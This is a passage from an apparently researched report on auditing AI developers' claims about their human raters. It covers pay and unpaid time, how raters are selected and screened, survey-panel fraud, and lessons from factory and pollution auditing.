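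Unpaid time also varied widely around the average. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification spent about 20% of their time unpaid, compared with 43% for the rest, though only 21 of the 100 workers had the qualification. Anthropic hired Masters workers for its 2022 project, so a general figure for MTurk may overstate their unpaid work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites another estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, or about 23% of total working time.

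These percentages cannot replace a developer's own records, because the studies are old and many raters now work for vendors that pay by the hour instead of by the task.

### What data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a newer report from AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers people who work for such vendors. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, based on 137 usable answers, and the median week had 29 paid hours. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. About a quarter were not paid for training, and 53% were not paid for qualification tests. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours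 a week would average $11.76 an hour.

Some of the unpaid time is spent on the tasks themselves. A rater at Telus described a timer that limits pay to a task's estimated length, so ten minutes of work on a five-minute task earns five minutes' pay. A former Outlier worker said tasks on some projects expired after an hour, and anyone who had not finished by then got nothing.

The union tested the survey on its own members, then spread it through social media and worker networks. People with a grievance may have been more likely to see and answer it, while others may have stayed silent because of a non-disclosure agreement. The $15 median therefore applies to those who answered, and may not be close to the median for US data workers. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective hourly pay. Of these, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period, but workers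 who suspect they are underpaid have more reason to do the calculation.

A larger survey can have the opposite bias. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes European research that collected over 5,000 answers by posting a short questionnaire as a task on several platforms. This method reaches people who are still active and misses those who quit or lost their accounts. That could matter for questions about pay, since 31% of respondents to the American survey said a vendor had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension.

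Workers may also misremember how much unpaid time they spent. Most of the workers whom Toxtli and colleagues followed estimated more unpaid time than the log recorded, typically 14% more, though the log left out some activities, which may explain part of the difference.

One respondent to such a survey can refute a claim that no rater earned less than some amount, if the auditor traces that person's payments and hours and confirms the shortfall. To estimate how common underpayment is, the auditor should draw names at random from the payout file, including raters who have left, and ask them the same questions.

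### Testing the claim

The auditor should start by matching the payout file to bank records that show what raters received after fees. A balance on the platform's website is not enough, because the rater may never receive the money. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a colleague who lost access to nearly $1,000 in his account and got the account back two years later.

Next, the auditor recomputes each rater's hours from the task logs. Timesheets are weaker evidence because a vendor can falsify them, as some factories have done with their wage records. The auditor should request logs of all activity on the rater's account, including training, tests, and tasks that expired or that the rater gave up. Expired tasks leave no label, so an auditor who started from the finished labels would miss much of the unpaid work. Comparing the time each task took with the time the vendor paid for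 would expose a timer that limits pay.

Deductions for rejected work and clawbacks, in which a vendor takes back money it has already credited, may appear as negative entries weeks later. The payout records should therefore run well past the end of the period the claim covers.

No log covers some of the time raters spend, such as watching for tasks or reading guidelines in a separate document. The auditor has to ask raters about this time, preferably over the past week, which they will remember better than the past year. Volunteers could also install an extension like the one Toxtli and colleagues built, which detected whether a worker was active on a page but did not record what they typed.

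The auditor does not need an exact figure for these hours, only whether they exceed a limit:

most unlogged hours allowed = (money kept / benchmark) − logged hours

If the benchmark is $12 an hour, the claim holds for the rater who kept $427.50 only if they worked at most 35.6 hours that week. They were paid for 30 hours, so at most 5.6 hours can have been unpaid. If the log already shows four unpaid hours of tests and training, a credible account of two hours' unpaid waiting is enough to refute the claim for that rater.

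### Which benchmark, and whose pay?

Living-wage benchmarks estimate the cost of food, housing, health care and other essentials, and their publishers may assume different family sizes and working hours. A living wage can be far above the legal minimum wage. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas (Common Dreams, 2025), median pay after costs was $5.12 an hour, nearly 30% below the federal minimum wage and roughly 70% below a living wage for a single adult without dependents. The 127 respondents were not a random sample, but the comparison shows how much the size of a shortfall depends on the benchmark. Even if Scale AI's statement about minimum wages were true everywhere, it would not support a claim about living wages.

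Many pay benchmarks are monthly, and converting them to hourly rates requires an assumption about hours worked. A benchmark of $1,200 a month is $7.50 an hour for someone who works 160 hours and about $5.77 for someone who works 208. A rater with effective pay of $6.50 an hour would fall below the first rate but above the second, so the developer should state the benchmark's publisher, date, region and hours.

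Comparing monthly totals without converting them to hourly rates can also mislead. Raymond (2026) found that surveyed data workers in Egypt earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms, when the monthly minimum wage was $147. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so they earned roughly $1.10 an hour, compared with about $0.71 for someone earning the minimum wage over a 48-hour week. Their hourly pay looks adequate by that standard, yet three quarters of them depended on platforms to pay their bills. A developer that claims to pay a living wage by the hour should also publish how many hours its raters typically get.

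Averages can also hide low pay, especially now that some vendors recruit highly paid experts. Suppose 390 raters have effective pay of $8 an hour and 10 lawyers have $400, and all work the same number of hours. The average is $17.80, well above a $12 benchmark, although 390 of the 400 people earn less than that. An average over several months can likewise hide a month of unpaid tests if the same person earned well in another month.

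To test the claim "none below the living wage", the auditor should calculate every rater's effective pay for each month from the records and rank the results. If any rater's pay is below the living wage, the claim is false and no interviews are needed to show it. Otherwise, the auditor should interview the raters whose pay is closest to the living wage, because a few unlogged hours would push them below it. A random sample of the others is also worth checking, since a rater with high recorded pay may have spent weeks waiting for work.

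Some vendors will not have the records needed to check pay. According to HRreview, Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, found in 2025 that only four of 16 platforms could show that their workers consistently earned at least the local minimum wage after costs. Fairwork gives a point only for verifiable evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove that a platform underpays. Likewise, an auditor who can't reconstruct the hours should report the pay claim as unconfirmed, not false.

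## Were the raters selected as the developer says?

Payment records cover the people a vendor hired, but a claim about selection also concerns the people the vendor turned away, dismissed or never invited, who leave far fewer records. An auditor who sees only the final 4,000 raters can't tell whether the vendor drew them at random or kept those who gave the answers the developer wanted.

### What a selection log has to contain

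To select raters, a vendor first invites some of the people registered with it. Some of those invited take an entry test, and some pass. The vendor may then apply quotas, which limit how many people it accepts from each group, such as 2,000 women and 2,000 men. Raters can refuse tasks or leave, and the vendor or developer can remove them. Finally, the developer may give labels from an under-represented group more weight in training.

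Coyne lists many of these choices, including whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected responses. He finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons for them or none. Yet the choices can determine whose views reach the model. D'Alonzo and colleagues identify selecting and instructing raters as two stages that strongly affect what counts as good behavior.

To rebuild the path from pool to final raters, an auditor needs a log that includes the people who were unsuccessful:

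| Step | What the log should record | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | A dated list of everyone registered, with a code for each person | Whether the list omits people the vendor was paying at the time |
| Invitations | The rule for choosing people, and everyone it chose | Whether applying the rule again gives the same names |
| Entry test | The questions, the pass mark and every score | Whether anyone got in with a failing score |
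| Quotas | The limit for each group, and the date it filled | Whether the vendor turned away qualified people |
| Refusals | The tasks each rater declined | Whether some groups avoided certain topics |
| Removals | The date, the reason, who decided, and what happened to the labels | Whether the rule applied equally to everyone |
| Reweighting | The weight of each label | Whether the published shares describe the weighted data |

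If software made a random draw, the log should also include the seed, the starting number that makes the software produce the same list each time. The vendor should deposit each version of the log with someone outside the company as the work proceeds. Otherwise, it could write the log afterwards to make the selection look proper.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to researchers don't reliably identify raters and often lack detailed logs of which tasks went to whom. The logs matter because selection continues after hiring. A vendor could hire a balanced group and then send nearly all the questions about religion to one part of it.

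### From 60,000 people to 4,000

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which claims that it drew its raters "at random from the vendors' pools", produces a complete log. The numbers are invented:

| Stage | People | Women | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in the pools on January 1 | 60,000 | 30,000 (50%) | 12,000 (20%) |
| Invited at random | 15,000 | 7,500 (50%) | 3,000 (20%) |
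| Took the entry test | 9,000 | 4,000 (44%) | 1,500 (17%) |
| Passed | 6,000 | 2,600 (43%) | 800 (13%) |
| Accepted under the quotas | 4,400 | 2,200 (50%) | 560 (13%) |
| Remained after removals | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 400 (10%) |

The invitations were random, since everyone in the pools had a one-in-four chance of getting one. But an invited person under 50 had a 30% chance of becoming one of the 4,000 raters, compared with about 13% for someone older. The developer could therefore truthfully write that it "invited people at random", but it would mislead readers if it wrote that it "drew its raters at random".

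The quotas hide part of this. Women were less likely than men to take the test, and the vendor made up for it by accepting 85% of the women who passed and 65% of the men. The published share of women is therefore exactly 50%, the same as in the pools. There was no quota for age, and the share of older people halved.

The auditor can rerun the draw with the seed recorded in the log, which should produce the same 15,000 names. If the seed is missing, the auditor can still compare the people invited with the pool. In 95% of random draws, between about 2,920 and 3,080 of the 15,000 people would be aged 50 or over, so a count of 2,600 would be strong evidence that the draw wasn't random. A count of 3,000 would be weaker evidence that it was random, because a vendor could balance the ages and still choose its favorites within each age group.

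Next, the auditor applies the pass mark to all 9,000 scores and looks for final raters who were never invited, such as a project manager's friends. The auditor should also contact some of the people the log lists as having failed, since a vendor could invent applicants to make its selection look rigorous.

In this example, the auditor would need to find out why the vendor removed 29% of the older raters it had accepted but only 6% of the younger ones. If the reason was a minimum working speed, the rule may have unintentionally favored younger people. If the log records no reason, the auditor can't rule out that managers removed people whose judgments they disliked.

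A developer could try to correct the age gap by reweighting. If every rater produced the same number of labels, giving each label from an older rater a weight of 2.25 would restore their share to 20%. This would reduce precision modestly, as the 4,000 raters would then be worth about 3,600 equally weighted ones. But reweighting assumes that the 400 older people who remained judge answers as the other 2,600 invited older people would have. If the speed rule drove out careful readers, the developer would only be giving more weight to the judgments of fast ones.

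### Why meeting quotas doesn't make a sample random

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so a statistician can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth, even for traits that nobody measured. With a quota sample, a vendor can fill each group with whoever answers first. The totals for age and sex then match the population because the vendor made them match, so they aren't evidence that the sample matches on other traits.

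Suppose 20% of adults spend most of the day online, and 70% of them find a blunt answer from a chatbot acceptable, compared with 40% of other adults. Overall, 46% of adults would accept the blunt answer. But the adults who spend most of the day online also see new tasks first, so they might fill 80% of the places in a quota panel. In that panel, 64% would accept the answer. The panel could therefore overstate acceptance by 18 percentage points even if it matched the census on age and sex.

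Adding quotas would help only if they covered the traits that affect how people judge chatbots, and nobody knows in advance which traits those are. An auditor can confirm that a developer met its quotas and should report only that, because calling the raters "representative" is a stronger claim. Even a random sample from a vendor's pool represents only that pool, which consists of people who heard about the platform, wanted the work and had the equipment to do it.

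### Screening for agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their raters very differently in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues gave prospective InstructGPT raters a screening test and compared their responses with those of OpenAI's researchers. The candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote sample answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers used "soft cutoffs", including 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, but made the final choice subjectively.

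Anthropic selected raters more loosely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they spot-checked the writing of their most productive workers. They did not filter workers for agreement. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

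Screening applicants for agreement with the researchers can change the mix of raters more than the pass mark suggests. Suppose 60% of applicants share the researchers' general outlook and agree with them on 80% of questions, while the other 40% agree on 70%. If the test has 40 questions and a pass mark of 75%, about 84% of the first group would pass and 31% of the second. This fairly small difference in outlook would halve the second group's share, from 40% of applicants to about 20% of those who pass. A table of the raters' ages and nationalities might not show this change.

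Testing raters for agreement with the developer's staff is sensible if they are meant to judge as the staff would, which Coyne calls extension. If they are meant to have authority over how the model behaves, the same test lets the developer choose raters who already agree with it. The developer should therefore publish the test along with any claim that its raters speak for the public.

High agreement among screened raters is weak evidence that their judgments are correct, because the developer selected people who agree. Bai and colleagues describe the 63% agreement between their researchers and workers as poor compared with OpenAI's projects. OpenAI's screening probably explains some of that gap, though the tasks also differed.

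Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried international MTurk workers and found the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. They also banned a few workers for very poor data. The group of workers changed during the project, and the researchers suspect that its quality improved.

Neither company's choices would be easy to reconstruct today. Test scores alone can't explain a subjective decision, and there is no set standard for "sophisticated" conversation. A developer can still use human judgment, but whoever decides should record the reason for each decision. The auditor could then ask an independent reviewer to assess a sample of candidates without seeing the original decisions, and compare the reviewer's decisions with the developer's.

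### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers may also remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that this apparent quality control can change what counts as harmful in the data. They used two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person had rated identical or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

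By this definition, about 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing just a few raters can reverse a majority. If six of ten raters call a prompt harmless and four call it harmful, removing three of the six leaves a majority who call it harmful.

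The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. A developer could therefore remove the inconsistent raters and change the verdicts on nearly a fifth of the prompts, while publishing almost the same table of ages and nationalities. The auditor could detect this only by recalculating the verdicts with the removed raters included, so the developer would need to keep their labels.

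It isn't clear that the filtered verdicts are better. The PluriHarms comparison used only 100 raters and seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some "inconsistent" raters may have noticed the difference. A rater who scores everything 100 is also perfectly consistent, so a filter would keep them. Such raters could explain some of the link between consistency and high harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

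A developer should therefore set its removal rule before it sees how the rule affects the results. If it tried five rules and kept the one that produced the model it liked best, the log should list all five.

### A decade of invented respondents

Survey companies also recruit panels of strangers, pay them for their answers and sell the results to clients who never meet the respondents. A recent criminal case shows that such a company can deceive its clients for a long time.

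In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight people linked to Op4G and Slice, two companies that sold survey responses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy*, three senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating data. They recruited people they called "ants", who posed as genuine respondents for a small fee per survey. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* reports over $10 million in bills for tainted work between 2014 and early 2025. In the later years, false data generated about 90% of the two companies' revenue.

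The ants were told how to answer screening questions, how long to stay on a survey and how to hide their location with a VPN. These instructions defeat three of the simplest checks, for eligibility, speed and country. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) adds that the companies often mixed genuine answers with invented ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". A client who checked a few respondents might therefore have found real ones.

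At least four of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Frank Hayden, Daniel Harriman and Ryan Stoudt did so in February and March 2026. WZID, a local radio station, later reported Frank Nappo's plea in *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. The court had scheduled sentencing for the first three in May and June, but Retraction Watch's August account mentions no sentences. The charges against the other four defendants are allegations.

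Investigators count at least 64 victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a mindfulness study funded by the National Institutes of Health. An FBI agent told him that not all of the data were fake, but there was no way to know how badly his own were affected. He collected all his data again and reached the same main findings, with slightly different numbers.

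That was lucky for Victorson, but it means auditors can't treat plausible results as good evidence that respondents are genuine. People who make money by inventing answers know roughly what clients expect. A vendor that knows which of two chatbot answers most people prefer could likewise invent plausible ratings.

### What the survey industry's schemes check

The survey industry has several schemes that are meant to help clients decide whom to trust. A data-labeling vendor could adopt any of them or copy the idea:

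| Scheme | Does anyone inspect the firm? | What do they inspect? | What does a client take on trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 20252 certification | Yes, a certification company | Procedures and examples of work, within a stated scope | That projects the assessor did not examine followed the procedures |
| AAPOR Transparency Initiative | Only its disclosures | Whether the firm publishes the required details | That the details are true |
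| ESOMAR's 37 questions | No | Nothing | All the answers |

ISO 20252 is an international standard for market, opinion and social research. Its third edition (ISO, 2019) now covers panels that companies recruit online or offline, according to BSI's *Market, opinion and social research, including insights and data analytics*. A firm that wants a certificate hires an assessor, who returns for follow-up audits. Global Matrix Survey's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued to a company in Delhi, states that the company passed an independent assessment and lists two yearly follow-ups.

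A client should check the scope of such a certificate. The one for Global Matrix Survey covers data collection, survey programming and data processing, but doesn't mention recruiting or managing a panel, so the client would have to ask whether the assessor looked at how the firm finds its respondents. The client should also check that a recognized accreditation body oversees the certifier, and ask for the results of the follow-up audits, since the certificate gives only their due dates.

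Of the three, only ISO certification could have exposed Op4G, if an assessor had picked a project and tried to trace its respondents to real people. An assessor who read only the company's written procedures could have found nothing wrong with them.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) runs the Transparency Initiative, whose members promise to publish details of their surveys, such as the population studied, how they recruited people and how they weighted the answers. AAPOR does not judge the quality of the methods. One reader of Retraction Watch's article recommended the initiative as a response to the fraud, but a company that invents respondents can also lie about how it recruited them.

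The initiative would help honest developers more. Under similar rules, a developer would have to name the population its raters are supposed to represent and say whether it had reweighted the labels, which would give an auditor specific claims to test.

ESOMAR, an international association for the research industry, offers clients 37 questions to ask a company that sells access to respondents. Internet Research Bureau publishes its answers in *ESOMAR-37*, where it says it was founded in May 2011. A client could check that date in a company register, but would need access to the company's files to check many of the answers about recruitment. The questions are still useful if the client writes the answers into the contract, because a false answer would then be a breach.

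Membership of a trade body is weaker evidence still. According to Daily Research News Online's *Eight Charged in US Court with $10m Survey Fraud* (2025), Slice belonged to the Insights Association, the American industry's professional body, which suspended it only after the indictment. The association called the case an isolated incident and advised clients to vet vendors thoroughly and ask about sampling and verification. Clients should do both, but a company that coaches people to answer screening questions can also prepare its sales staff for clients' questions.

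### Catching invented respondents

Re-contacting respondents is the most direct test for invented interviews, but it could have missed many of the ants, who were real people and could truthfully have said by telephone that they had filled in the surveys. The auditor also has to check that each person matches their profile and doesn't hold several others. If half of a project's respondents were ants with false profiles, full identity checks on five random respondents would have a 97% chance of including at least one ant.

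The answers can also reveal invented raters. Someone who has to produce hundreds of interviews may copy old ones and change a few answers, so investigators look for nearly identical pairs. Suppose all 4,000 raters judged the same 100 test comparisons, and any two of them had a 73% chance of agreeing on each one, as in the InstructGPT project. A given pair would rarely agree on 90 or more, but 4,000 raters form about eight million pairs, so around 200 pairs would do so by chance. Even among that many pairs, agreement on 98 or more would almost never happen by chance, so the auditor should start with any pairs that agree that often. Real raters who think alike will agree more often than this calculation assumes, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a rater was invented.

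An auditor can also compare groups of raters, because invented answers often have fewer skipped questions, fewer odd opinions and less variation than real ones. If one vendor's raters never refuse a task, never change their minds and finish at the same steady pace, the auditor should check the identities of more of them.

A dishonest vendor could now use AI to invent raters instead of copying data. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that took surveys in the character of an assigned person. It remembered its earlier answers, matched its writing to the person's education and passed almost all of the standard attention checks, questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. A vendor could use such an agent to create 500 raters with different ages, opinions and habits, and even have some of them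 fail the entry test. The log would look convincing, and only evidence from outside the answers, such as identity checks and bank records, could expose the fraud.

An auditor should also interview the vendor's recruiters and project managers, including some who have left, without their bosses present, and ask each of them whether anyone ever told applicants what to answer. The fraud at Op4G came to light because of Kristen Tripphahn, who joined as chief operating officer in February 2022 and wrote that she discovered it six months later. By then it had been running for about eight years.

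## What has supply-chain auditing shown about checking claims on labour?

Clothing brands, like AI developers, make claims about workers at other companies. Since journalists found sweatshop conditions in the supply chains of Nike and other brands in the 1990s, brands have relied on social audits, which are private inspections that check whether a workplace follows the law or a buyer's code of conduct. These audits have often failed, and researchers have studied why more closely than they have studied audits of data work.

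### From a factory to a rater's home

A typical social audit takes a few days at most. Auditors meet the managers, read wage and time records, walk through the building and interview workers. They then report what they found and propose a plan to correct it. Raters who work at home have no shared building, so some steps need a substitute:

| Step | In a factory | For raters at home |
|---|---|---|
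| Opening meeting | Managers describe the site and hand over a list of workers | The vendor describes its projects and hands over a list of accounts, including subcontractors' |
| Document review | Contracts, wage records and timesheets | Rater agreements, payout files and task logs |
| Walk-through | Auditors count people, test exits and open locked rooms | Auditors watch a random sample of live sessions, with the raters' consent |
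| Worker interviews | Private conversations, ideally away from the factory | Calls outside the vendor's platform, in the rater's language |
| Corrective plan | The factory repays wages or unlocks an exit by an agreed date | The vendor repays raters, and the developer corrects its claim |

The factory walk-through is the hardest step to replace. An auditor can count the people at the machines and compare the total with the payroll. Watching a live feedback session covers only one account and doesn't show who else is in the room.

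Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites a survey of 250 fashion brands in which only 10% reported interviewing workers away from the factory. Such interviews may be easier with raters who work from home, because they are already away from their managers, though the vendor may still monitor their screens.

### Certified three weeks before the fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, published by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, describes a building with no fire alarms, permanently locked exits on the second floor and an illegally built wooden mezzanine that burned quickly and blocked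 the stairs. Survivors said they had been threatened with dismissal if they didn't lie to auditors.

The Italian company RINA issued the certificate but never visited the factory, according to the campaign. It subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, which the standard's accreditation body had not approved. After the fire, the organization behind the standard said RINA was solely responsible, while RINA blamed the government for not following up on inspections.

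RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire. That may be true of the doors, since a manager can unlock them for a day. But police investigators estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building when the fire started, and the social security register listed only 268 of the factory's employees. A gap that large probably existed during the audit too, and an auditor could have found it by comparing a headcount with the register. A developer that relies on a vendor's certificate should therefore ask which firm did the audit and whether it checked the vendor's list of workers against any other source.

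In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited Phantom Apparel, one of the factories inside, in June 2012. According to OECD Watch, a network that tracks complaints against multinational companies, survivors and campaign groups alleged that the auditors failed to accurately report labour abuses, including child labour and forced overtime, and described the building's construction quality as good. A German government office mediated between the two sides, but the talks ended in 2018 without an agreement.

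If the allegation about the building is correct, the auditors gave an opinion on something they should have left to a structural engineer. An auditor of raters could make a similar mistake by vouching for the qualifications of a vendor's doctors after checking only its payroll.

### False books, coached workers and hidden subcontractors

Some factories keep two sets of wage and time records, and the set they show auditors lists higher pay and shorter hours than the real one. *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, cites a Fair Labor Association finding that 40% of the suppliers it audited in 2010 presented fake wage records. It also describes consultants in India and China who created papers for entire teams of nonexistent workers, or took auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they meant to inspect.

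A vendor could do the same by setting up a project for auditors to see, staffed by verified and well-paid raters. The auditor should therefore use the developer's training data to choose which projects to examine, without taking suggestions from the vendor.

Managers also coach workers on what to say to auditors. Transparentem interviewed workers away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge, and found evidence of deception at most of the nearly 20 factories and mills it investigated in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. The sites were not a random sample and the investigators did not ask everyone the same questions, so the findings can't establish a rate for the industry. Transparentem also cites a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, in which 40% said they had met workers who seemed to have been coached.

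Workers may go along with this because they fear losing their jobs if buyers cancel orders. Raters have the same reason to protect a vendor that depends on one large client. An auditor in Thailand and Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that when workers deny working overtime, he asks whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. An auditor of raters could likewise ask, "What did you do the last time there were no tasks?" instead of "Were you paid for all your hours?"

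False records can make working conditions look much better than they are. In The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, researchers at Cornell University report that about 45% of 40,458 factory audits rested on falsified or unreliable information. These audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. The researchers signed nondisclosure agreements to obtain the data, so outsiders can't easily check how they identified unreliable audits.

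Even an honest audit can miss problems that workers are afraid to discuss. ELEVATE, an auditing firm, surveyed workers in India, and 28% reported sexual harassment. Only 0.8% of its audits there detected inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment. The gap is more striking because the first figure is a share of workers and the second is a share of audits, and one harassed worker should be enough for an audit to record a finding. An auditor who asks raters about pay only in a formal interview could miss underpayment in the same way, so adding an anonymous survey would help.

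Some of the work also happens in places that auditors never see. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* analyzed more than 30,000 orders from one manager of clothing supply chains and found that suppliers had subcontracted 36% of them without authorization. The figure may not apply to other companies, and nobody has measured the equivalent for data work. But 36% is high enough to cast doubt on a vendor's unsupported claim that it has no subcontractors.

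### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors about pressure from clients. One sent her supervisor more than 20 findings about a factory in Myanmar and got the report back with only nine of them, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. The owner of an auditing firm said suppliers try to find out whether an auditor is "strict or flexible" and mention that 50 or 100 more audits could follow.

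Low prices also limit what auditors can do. Human Rights Watch cites a study of a large supplier whose audits cost between $645 and $3,700 each. Re-contacting 400 raters for half-hour interviews would take 200 hours. Even the top price would pay interviewers only $18.50 an hour, with nothing left for examining records.

Audit reports are also usually secret. Canning (2025), in *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, notes that they often belong to whoever paid for them, so neither the public nor the workers may see the findings. Canning also accuses the auditing firm Intertek of writing up one audit of a Thai factory three different ways to suit its client. The factory's workers had a case before the UK courts when Canning wrote. A developer that advertises an independent audit should publish the auditor's full report, with raters' personal details removed.

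#### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system:

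- **Random assignment:** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot.
- **Central payment:** A common fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant in the first year, enough to cover an average audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than the required tests would usually cost.
- **Back-checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
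- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

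Average pollution from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. When the researchers capped a few extreme readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

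Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old rules, and not just a few dishonest firms, were to blame. The researchers introduced the parts of the new system as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect.

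#### A similar system for raters

Developers could pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would hire auditors and assign them to vendors at random. A second team would repeat a fifth of the auditors' re-contact checks. If an auditor claimed to have confirmed 200 raters but had invented five of the conversations, repeating 40 of the checks would have about a 68% chance of including at least one invented conversation. If the auditor had invented 20, the chance would be 99%.

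Back-checks work best for claims that a second team can confirm without relying on the rater's word. The team can confirm that a rater exists or received a payment, much as an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again. But a second interview about ethnicity would only collect the rater's own answer again.

The experiment also suggests that results clustered just inside a limit are a warning sign. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. If a developer claims to pay at least $12 an hour and most of its raters appear to earn between $12.00 and $12.50, the auditor should recompute their hours. The vendor may have set pay at the benchmark, but it may also have adjusted the recorded hours to make pay appear to meet it.

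Honest reports changed the plants' behavior partly because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A developer caught exaggerating its number of raters may face only bad publicity. Better auditors would still give readers more accurate information, but a vendor would have less reason to improve than the plants had.

### Which auditors report more problems?

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time and controlled for several other differences. An average audit reported 6.5 violations:

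| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all female, instead of all male | About 5% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
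| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year of experience added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. The training courses taught skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls, so someone auditing raters would probably benefit more from practice with task logs than from another degree.

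These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands in this dataset nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less control over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. The two studies also measured different things. Short and colleagues counted reported violations, without back-checks to show how many the auditors missed. Fewer reported violations could mean a more lenient audit or a better factory, although comparing each factory with itself reduces that problem.

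The result for unannounced visits is surprising, given how much factories prepare for auditors. The estimate is imprecise, so notice may still matter. But unannounced visits alone are unlikely to make an audit reliable, because a practiced factory may keep false books ready all year. For audits of claims about raters, it would be more useful to rotate auditors between vendors, have an outside party pay them, and train them to find false payment records.

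### Checking at the narrowest point

Auditing every workplace in a long supply chain may be impossible, so some industries focus their audits on a stage that most of the material passes through. For tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which have helped to finance armed groups in eastern Congo, that stage is smelting or refining. There are many thousands of mines and far more products, but only a few hundred large smelters and refiners. They also mix metal from different mines, which makes its origin hard to trace afterwards.

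Under the electronics industry's main scheme, auditors examine a smelter's purchase records and compare the material it bought with the metal it sold. A phone maker can then ask its suppliers which smelters they use and check the names against a public list, without having to visit the mines itself.

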